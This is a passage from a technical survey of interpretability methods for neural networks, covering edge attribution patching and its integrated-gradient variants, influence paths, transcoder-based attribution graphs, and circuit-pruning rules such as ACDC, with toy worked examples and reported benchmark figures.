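|---|---|---|---|
| x → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x → f0 → output | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x → f1 → output | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | 4 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Sum | 12 | 6 | 8 |

Only the averaged scores add up to the true total effect of 8. The clean-gradient scores add up to more than 10, the sum of the exact effects, because they extend the slope of f1 past the point where f1 flattens out.

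The averaged scores must sum to the total change in the output, because adding the slope over every small step from 0 to 2 gives that change, and the chain rule splits each slope into one part per path. But this doesn't show that any single score is right. Averaging divides the 2 units from f1 in proportion to what each path feeds into it, which gives scores of 2/3 and 4/3, while in the exact tests each path through f1 had an effect of 2 or 0. Dividing the units this way is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict the effect of cutting a path.

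### Averaging between the two inputs

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) extends this averaging to edges. Its method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring which parts of an input matter. EAP-IG is meant to fix a problem with EAP, which gives an edge a score near zero if its gradient is near zero on the clean run, even when fully corrupting the edge would change the output a lot.

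EAP-IG keeps the change in the sender's output and replaces the single gradient with an average over m blended inputs:

EAP-IG score of u → v = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · average, for k = 1 to m, of the gradient at v's input when the model runs on corrupted + (k/m) × (clean − corrupted)

The blends mix token embeddings and don't correspond to any real text. KL divergence works here because its gradient is no longer zero once the model runs on a blend. With m steps, the gradient computation takes m times as long as in EAP. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues used only five, and three did about as well as fifty in their tests on three tasks.

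With five steps, the toy network's path scores sum to 8.4 instead of 8, but this error seems not to matter much. Hanna and colleagues tried averaging only two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, and this did as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. Much of the benefit probably comes from using gradients from more than one point.

Edge scores in a real model don't have the guarantee that holds for the toy network's paths, even with unlimited steps. EAP-IG multiplies the sender's whole change by an average gradient. This product matches the true integral when the sender's output moves steadily in a straight line as the input changes. Token embeddings move that way, but the outputs of later heads and MLPs generally don't.

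In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues blended the activations of each component instead of the input embeddings. This method has to go through the model layer by layer, so it takes longer in deep models. Hanna and colleagues found that the resulting circuits were about as good as those from their own method.

### Avoiding the flat stretches

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, for one edge in the IOI task, the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line between two inputs. They call such stretches saturation regions and argue that gradients sampled there make the scores unreliable.

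Their method builds its route step by step, starting from the clean activation. At each step, it compares the model's current output with its output for the corrupted activation, then moves in the direction that reduces the squared difference between them fastest. The main experiments use five steps. The score is again the sender's change multiplied by the average gradient, but the gradients are now taken at points on this route.

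EAP-GP improved the circuits, most of all on IOI. Zhang and colleagues kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges and measured faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when all the other edges are corrupted. On IOI, the EAP-GP circuit scored 80.1%, against 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. All three scored above 96% on the task of completing a range of years. The IOI run took 233 seconds with EAP-GP, 50 with EAP-IG and 13 with EAP. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuit worse.

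The case for EAP-GP rests on the circuits it finds, and it is less clear that it estimates the effects of edges more accurately. A flat stretch can be a real property of the network, as in the toy network, where f1 is flat for two-thirds of the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. If all the samples came from the remaining third, the slope would be 1 every time and the estimated total would be 12, which is wrong. EAP-GP also multiplies by the straight-line change even though its route can bend, so its scores need not add up to the total effect either.

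### Following influence along whole paths

The idea of scoring paths by multiplying derivatives is older than EAP. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, started from the requirement that the influences of all paths from an input to an output should add up to the input's total influence. The chain rule satisfies this automatically:

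influence of s on t = sum over all paths from s to t of the product of the derivatives along the path

They averaged each product along a line between two inputs, as in the last column of the table above. Their model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. They studied how it matches a verb to its subject in sentences such as "the boys behind the tree run". The output was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. The line ran from the midpoint between the embeddings of the subject's singular and plural forms to the embedding of its actual form, which isolates grammatical number from the rest of the word's meaning.

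The path that carried the most positive influence always ran from the subject into the first layer's memory cell, then up to the second layer's cell, where it stayed until the verb. When the verb directly followed a singular subject, there were 16 paths and this one carried 47% of the positive influence. In the longest sentences there were 41,561 paths and it carried 3% to 7%, compared with about 0.002% per path if the influence were split evenly. The influence of an intervening noun such as "tree" took the same route. If the noun's grammatical number differed from the subject's, it usually pushed the model towards the wrong verb.

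Lu and colleagues checked these results by replacing the values of selected gates, the units that control the memory cells, with their averages. Removing the subject's main path reduced accuracy to between 51% and 55%, close to chance. Removing the intervening noun's main path raised accuracy from 87% to 93% in one set of sentences and from 96% to 99% in another. Keeping only the subject's main path gave around 70% accuracy in both sets. So the subject's main path was necessary, but the thousands of weaker paths also contributed.

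Listing every path was possible for these short sentences but not for a transformer. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted at least 10^11 paths through the attention heads and skip connections of BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words. They therefore scored patterns. A pattern is a list of nodes that stands for every path visiting those nodes in order, whatever route it takes between them. The chain rule gives a pattern's influence without listing the paths, as the averaged product of the derivatives from each node in the list to the next. In the toy network, the pattern "x, f1, output" covers both paths through f1. Its influence is 2, exactly what f1 adds, and it doesn't have to be divided between the two paths.

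The search starts from a pattern containing only the input word and the output, which covers every path between them. At each step, it adds the node in the next layer that keeps the influence highest, until a single path is left. Because the search is greedy, it can miss the best path. On six grammar tasks, the paths it found made up less than two millionths of all paths but carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence. Three-quarters of the nodes on these paths were skip connections, which a map of attention alone would have left out.

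They tested the chosen nodes by setting everything else to zero. When they kept one position per layer for each helpful word, with all its heads, the model was 96% to 100% accurate on the grammar tasks. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 89% when they kept only one head or skip connection per layer. These figures don't show that the remaining network works like the original. On one task, making a pronoun agree in gender, the full model was right only 73% of the time and the reduced one 99%, probably because the researchers had kept only paths from words that push the model towards the right answer.

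Later researchers have also applied gradient scores to single neurons. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network trained to find shortest distances in a graph. Theory predicts an optimal circuit of 10 parameters for this network. EAP and EAP-IG both found that circuit among 18,240 edges. Ranking the edges by the size of their weights also found it, so this was an easy test.

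### How close the estimates come to exact patching

Syed and colleagues found that EAP agreed only weakly with exact patching in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. EAP scores explained 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and judging by the line of best fit, EAP roughly doubled the size of effects. The outliers they examined were all edges from the embeddings. As they gradually corrupted one of these edges, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the start overshot, which is the same failure as with f1 in the toy network.

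EAP-IG improves on EAP in some ways but not others. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores always correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects, and that EAP's correlation was always lower. Yet EAP-IG's average error was hardly any smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact one. Most edges have almost no effect, so the full ranking mostly reflects the order of edges that don't matter. Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching. Underestimating even one edge can also matter a great deal. On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and its circuits failed completely until they contained about a thousand edges.

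Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the cause of these errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They studied single heads and neurons, not edges. A second-order Taylor expansion adds a term for curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the activation moves:

error ≈ ½ × (change in activation)ᵀ × H × (change in activation)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. The relevant curvature is that of the whole downstream network, which was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

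Zhang and Wang computed the network-wide term and added it to the estimate, either once or in five smaller steps. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
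| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Errors of this size can change which components a researcher studies. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which is part of the IOI circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. One correction moved it up to 12th.

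The correction worked well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but a single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation were too large for the expansion. The correction barely helped with recalling facts. In theory, ever smaller steps should converge on the exact effect, so an error near 50% after five steps is surprising. The method also assumes smooth curves, but f1 in the toy network has a sharp corner and is straight on either side of it. A single correction would therefore leave the estimate for the edge from f0 to f1 at 4, when the true effect is 2. Five smaller steps would reduce it to 2.4, but only because the slope is measured again at each step.

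The correction also takes a lot of compute. By Zhang and Wang's count, it needs two backward passes per head and prompt, while patching the head exactly needs one forward pass. For individual heads, exact patching therefore seems to be more accurate and to use less compute. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only suspicious components, which they identify by comparing the size of the curvature term with the original estimate. On the IOI task with GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

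Four months later, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the computing budget for exact patches instead. On a single prompt, the estimates for many neurons are wrong in the same direction, so the researchers patched a small representative sample of neurons exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest of the budget for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimated effects. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model, it was 14% to 18% lower.

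The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the result worse in eight of nine settings. Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, but relying on this is risky. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on IOI in one of the two models tested.

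Even perfect estimates of edge effects would not guarantee a good circuit. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact patching scores. On IOI, these circuits were clearly better, with faithfulness above 80%, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. But on a task where the model names the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges and the circuits from exact scores did not. They caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so by leaving out heads that hurt performance. Exact scores are also limited because they measure each edge with all the others intact, while a circuit removes thousands of edges at once.

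## Adding up influence over all paths in attribution graphs

Gradient scores are inaccurate when the network downstream of an edge is nonlinear. Some researchers avoid this by building a substitute network in which, on one chosen prompt, each part affects the input of every later part linearly. They can then compute these direct effects exactly and use a matrix formula to add up influence over every path. The diagram of these effects is called an attribution graph. Its edges are exact only for the substitute, so its value depends on how closely the substitute works like the original model.

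### Replacing the MLPs

The MLPs are the hardest part to make linear. A transcoder is a learned stand-in for an MLP. It takes the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has far more hidden units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are its features. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used 24,576 features for each MLP in GPT-2 small. For an MLP input x:

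activation of feature i = max(0, eᵢ · x + bias)

transcoder output = sum over all features of (activation of i) × dᵢ + bias

The encoder vector eᵢ determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Training minimises the squared difference between the features' combined output and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty that keeps most feature activations at zero. Sparse autoencoders also learn features, but they reconstruct the same activations they take as input, so an analyst who uses them still needs gradients or patching to trace influence through the MLP.

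With transcoders, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same token is:

(activation of i) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. For effects that travel between tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues also made each attention head a linear map by fixing the attention patterns at their values for the prompt, as Elhage and colleagues did in their path expansion.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built on this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their cross-layer transcoder has features that read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

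When the transcoder replaces every MLP at once, its errors build up from layer to layer. In the 18-layer model, the full replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

### An exact match on one prompt

A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling constants of layer normalisation. Every activation and logit then matches the original model's. *Latent Planning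 Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

The substitute matches the model by construction, so the match is not evidence that it reaches its answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

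The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. In the toy network, f1 works like a feature with a threshold of 4. On the clean input, it receives 2 from x and 4 from f0, so its input is 6 and its output is 2. The two edge weights are exact, but they add up to f1's input rather than its output. Linearity therefore makes the direct effect on a feature's input exact, but removing one of those inputs could still switch the feature off.

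### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- the embedding of each token in the prompt
- each active feature at each position where it is active
- an error node for each constant that was added back
- the logits of likely next tokens

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the substitute explains where the error came from. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is:

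edge weight = (activation of s) × w(s→t)

Here w(s→t) sums the contributions of every path from the decoder of s to the encoder of t that uses only attention heads and skip connections. A step through a head multiplies the signal by the head's attention weight and its output matrix, and a skip connection leaves the signal unchanged. One edge can therefore represent many paths in the original computation graph. A single backward pass from each target, with the gradient blocked at every nonlinear component, finds all of that target's incoming edges.

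Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The main paths in the graph started at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each ran through features that promote the word's first letter, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other edges ran from the words to the logit through attention heads alone.

### The sum over all paths

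The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers need a way to rank nodes. A node's direct edge to the output isn't enough to rank it, because the node may affect the output mainly through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same target node, so that each node's incoming weights sum to 1. They put these normalized weights in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

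Multiplying A by itself combines edges into paths. Entry (i, j) of A² is the sum, over every intermediate node m, of the weight from j to m times the weight from m to i. In the same way, entry (i, j) of Aᵏ adds up the weight products of all paths with k edges from j to i. The total over paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The graph has no cycles, so no path can be longer than some number n, and every power of A beyond Aⁿ is zero. The formula follows from multiplying out:

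(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ) = I − Aⁿ⁺¹ = I

An example graph has an input, two features a and b, and one output. The normalised weights are 0.6 for a → out, 0.4 for b → out, 0.5 for in → a, 0.5 for b → a, and 1 for in → b.

| Source | Paths with one edge | Two edges | Three edges | Total influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
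| in | 0 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 | 1.0 |

Feature b has a weaker direct edge than a but more total influence, because it also acts through a. A feature's total influence can be read as the probability of passing through it on a walk backwards from the output, where each incoming edge is chosen with probability equal to its weight. For b, this probability is 70%.

Influence is a share of the traced input and doesn't measure how far the logit would fall without the node. In the toy network, normalising gives the four paths the same shares as the averaged gradients in the previous section, and those shares did not predict the effect of cutting a path. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts stored in a model, uses the same matrix formula to choose which parts to edit.

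The powers of A also show how long the important paths are. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", paths in the cross-layer graph had an average length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out real steps if the original model passes the signal from layer to layer.

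### Pruning by influence

Pruning takes two passes. The first ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence of all nodes. If there are several output tokens, each one counts in proportion to its probability. The second pass recomputes the influences in the smaller graph and scores each edge:

edge score = (normalised weight) × (influence of the target)

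Edge pruning keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. An output node has no influence on itself, so the formula uses its probability instead. In the small example, b → out scores 0.4 and b → a scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the edge with the lower weight ranks higher. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* multiplies B by the output weights in the wrong order. Implemented as written, it gives every node zero influence, because no edges leave the output.

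With these settings, the number of nodes usually falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, they show what different node thresholds do to the completeness score, which is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from errors or pruned nodes:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
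|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A simpler option is to drop every edge whose own weight is below a cut-off, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. But this can keep a strong edge into a feature that hardly affects the answer.

### Searching for paths instead

Dunefsky and colleagues searched for individual paths instead of summing over all of them. Their search starts from one feature and works backwards. At each step, it extends every path it has found and keeps only the N with the highest attributions. After a set number of steps, it merges the paths into a graph and counts each shared section only once.

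In the small example with N = 1, the search would keep a → out at the first step and discard b → out. It could still find b → a → out at the next step, but b would get a score of at most 0.3 instead of 0.7. The search also ranks attributions by signed value, so it discards strongly negative inputs. However, it doesn't need the whole graph, and it gives each path its own score.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to work out what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading the text that activates them. For one feature, the paths led back to a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this when they looked at the hidden examples.

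In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) keep the original MLPs. Their nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, trained on the outputs of attention layers and MLPs and on the residual stream, plus error nodes for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They score each node with averaged gradients, average the scores over many sentence pairs and keep the nodes above a threshold, then do the same for edges. They don't need to sum over paths separately, because the gradient of the metric already combines the signed contributions of all paths from a node to the output. The circuit describes a behaviour over a whole dataset, but its edges are estimates because the MLPs are still nonlinear.

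Marks and colleagues tested these circuits on subject-verb agreement by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B preserved most of the performance. When the nodes were neurons, preserving half of the performance took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

The comparison somewhat favours features. An error node contains everything the autoencoder missed at that point, which can be far more than one neuron holds, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand were even smaller, with 86 and 223 nodes, and reproduced only about 21% of the behaviour.

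### Checking paths in the original model

Researchers test an attribution graph's predictions about the original model by changing features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. A feature's total influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

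They also compared the local replacement model with the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the squared error was already about 40% of the size of the response, and the gap grew quickly over later layers. Long paths are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, and training larger transcoders didn't fix this.

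Tests of specific paths gave mixed results. Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98. This fits the graph well, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same pattern, reversing the features for a final 9 should give 92, as in 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

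These experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem, and they support the broad outline of a path more than the exact weights of its edges. If the graph has a path A → B → C, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B, because the attention patterns stay frozen and the link is linear. Only the effects on C and on the output really test the path. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

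### Why a head attends where it does

Fixing the attention patterns makes the algebra possible, but it can remove the most important part of an explanation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of copying in 2021, with induction heads.

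Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before the final normalising step, a head's attention score is the query vector times a matrix W times the key vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

attention score = sum over query features i and key features j of aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

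Here a is a feature's activation and v is its direction. In the "Sally" example, each important pair combined a query feature that searches for a name, or for an aunt or uncle's name, with a matching feature on "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which attention heads each edge passes through. Transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes through heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. They solved this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. But effects through MLPs are then no longer linear, so the method loses a main advantage of transcoders.

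They tested the explanation by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. When they froze all the other heads, they got the same effect by suppressing the features in fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. In another test, Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of a few heads changed its answer from "Yes" to "No".

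The method explains attention scores but not the full attention pattern, in which each position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. To explain why a head did not attend to a position, a researcher still has to look through the scores by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) similarly splits attention scores into interpretable parts in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

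*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changed the attention layers by further training GPT-2 so that most attention connections are zero. The retrained model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution, and took minutes to compute instead of hours. However, these graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work exactly like the original.

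*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention with sparse units, in addition to replacing the MLPs, and traced an induction circuit in a two-layer model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built replacements for both attention and the MLPs in Qwen3-1.7B.

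### Unexplained error

The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the small example, if an error node instead of b supplied half of a's input, the input's influence and the replacement score would both fall from 1 to 0.7. For one patent text, the 18-layer model's cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, because completeness counts each explained step even if the path later reaches an error node.

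Errors matter most on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the features that led the model to refuse, but not what had activated those features.

Progress since then has been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of features the transcoder uses vary between layers. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, compared with using the same number in every layer. The replacement score can also rise simply because the graph contains more features. Another design had the worst reconstruction but came second on this score because it used 452 features per token instead of 360.

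*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the replacement score measures reconstruction, and that a substitute should also be judged on how well it predicts when it runs as a whole, without corrections. It also finds that many transcoder features are essentially the MLP's own neurons, which weakens the case for training a transcoder at all.

### One prompt at a time

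Each graph explains one answer, and similar prompts can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes graphs harder to compare. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of the grouping.

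The products dᵢ · eⱼ don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could give one graph for all prompts. But with millions of features sharing one stream, many pairs have large products even though the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried weighting each product by how often its two features are active together. This removed many meaningless connections but also hid inhibition, since a feature that suppresses another is rarely active alongside it. Restricting the analysis to one narrow task worked better. Among the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections made arithmetical sense.

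Inhibition is also a problem in single graphs, because they contain only active features. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name switches them off. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore leaves them out, although their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

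### Paths that cancel

Taking absolute values also hides cancellation between paths. Suppose the edge from b to a in the small example were inhibitory, with a weight of −0.5. The two paths from b would then carry 0.4 and −0.3, which sum to 0.1, but b's influence would still be 0.7. Pruning would keep b as the most important feature, although removing it might change very little. Setting negative weights to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, would ignore the inhibitory path.

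The sum of absolute values is still useful, because a researcher may want to find two strong opposing paths, but it needs to be reported with the signed sum. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports both, as gross and net contributions. Its path scores are mathematically the same as the influence paths of Lu and colleagues, but it uses the ratio of gross to net to measure how much cancellation occurs among neurons and groups of paths.

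*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that when effects are linear, signed contributions along different paths add, so no correction is needed for paths that share edges. Researchers who combine attention weights across layers have avoided counting the same influence twice by treating the weights as pipe capacities and calculating the maximum flow. But maximum flow can't handle negative weights, and it measures how much influence could pass through the graph instead of how much arrives. In the original small example, the maximum flow from b to the output is 0.9, but the contributions along b's paths add up to only 0.7.

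## Choosing which edges and paths to keep

Attribution scores rank the edges of a graph, but researchers still have to decide which edges to include in the circuit. They can keep the highest-scoring edges, remove edges one at a time until the behaviour degrades, or look for complete paths. These procedures can produce different circuits even from the same scores.

### Four edges and two routes

Consider a graph with two routes from the input to the output, one through node a and one through node b. The edges have these scores:

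- in → a: 1
- a → out: 9
- in → b: 4
- b → out: 5

Exact patching would give the two edges on each route equal scores, because a and b each have only one input and one output. Gradient estimates can differ along a route, and in a real model both nodes would also have other inputs.

The simplest rule is to keep the k edges with the highest scores, as Syed and colleagues did with EAP. This only requires sorting the scores. With k = 2, the rule keeps a → out and b → out, but neither is connected to the input. If the experimenter corrupts everything outside this circuit, a and b receive only corrupted signals, so the circuit's output is exactly the corrupted output. With k = 3, the rule adds in → b, which completes a path from the input through b to the output. The edge a → out has the highest score but still contributes nothing.

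Hanna and colleagues instead grew their circuits backwards from the output node, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They liken this to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. This greedy method gives every edge a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input. In the example it adds a → out, b → out and in → b, in the same order as the simple ranking. The two rules differ when a strong edge leads into a node that hardly affects the output. The ranking adds such an edge early, whereas the greedy method can't add it until it has added one of that node's weak outgoing edges. Hanna and colleagues point out that both rules often leave edges that aren't on a complete path from input to output, which researchers then have to prune.

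Choosing complete paths avoids loose ends, but it requires a way to combine the scores along a path:

| Rule | in → a → out | in → b → out |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 10 | 9 |
| Largest product | 9 | 20 |
| Strongest weakest link | 1 | 4 |

The sum favours the route through a, and the other two rules favour the route through b.

Adding the scores assumes that each edge contributes separately and that a strong edge can make up for a weak one. But consecutive edges on a path carry the same signal, so the sum counts it more than once. The sum also raises a's score for its strong connection to the output, even though very little reaches a from the input.

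Multiplying the scores of a path's edges gives the path's contribution if each score is a rate at which the edge passes a signal on, like a derivative or a normalised weight in an attribution graph. If the scores are effects measured in logits, the product of two scores is in squared logits and has no clear meaning.

The weakest-link rule scores a path by its lowest-scoring edge, on the assumption that a path can carry no more than its weakest edge allows. The rule requires scores that measure capacity in a common unit, and it ignores every other edge on the path.

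Summing non-negative scores also favours long paths, since each extra edge can increase the total but never reduce it. Suppose the example also has a node c, with scores of 3 for in → c and 2 for c → b. The path in → c → b → out then has a sum of 10, compared with 9 for in → b → out, although both new edges are weaker than in → b. The product is also higher, at 30 compared with 20, but only because the scores are above 1. If every score were divided by 10, the products would be 0.03 for the longer path and 0.2 for the shorter one.

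### Cutting edges backwards from the output

Conmy and colleagues made no ranking at all. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests each edge by patching. It needs a computation graph, a set of clean prompts with matching corrupted ones, and a threshold τ:

1. Start with the whole graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, corrupt one incoming edge and measure the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the reduced graph.
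3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

ACDC tests each edge with all earlier removals still in place, so it takes some account of how edges interact, which a ranking based on the intact model can't do. But τ limits only the increase in divergence from each removal, not the total. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by just under τ can raise it by almost 1,000τ.

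The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. For example, a component that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q) acts as an OR gate, because its output is 1 if either p or q is 1. When both are 1, setting p to zero leaves the output at 1, so ACDC removes p. Setting q to zero would then change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps q. If it had tested q first, it would have kept p instead. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with an OR gate and confirmed that ACDC found only one of the two inputs. The order doesn't matter for an AND gate such as f1 in the toy network. Corrupting either input removes f1's whole contribution of 2, so ACDC would keep both edges at any threshold up to 2.

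By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers first, and within a layer it goes from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. For induction in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads in the opposite order, which they could not have predicted from the behaviour being studied.

ACDC runs the model once per edge for each batch of prompts. An IOI search took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor when each head was a single node, but some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3.88 million edges in the code-writing model CodeLlama-13B, which is too many to test one at a time.

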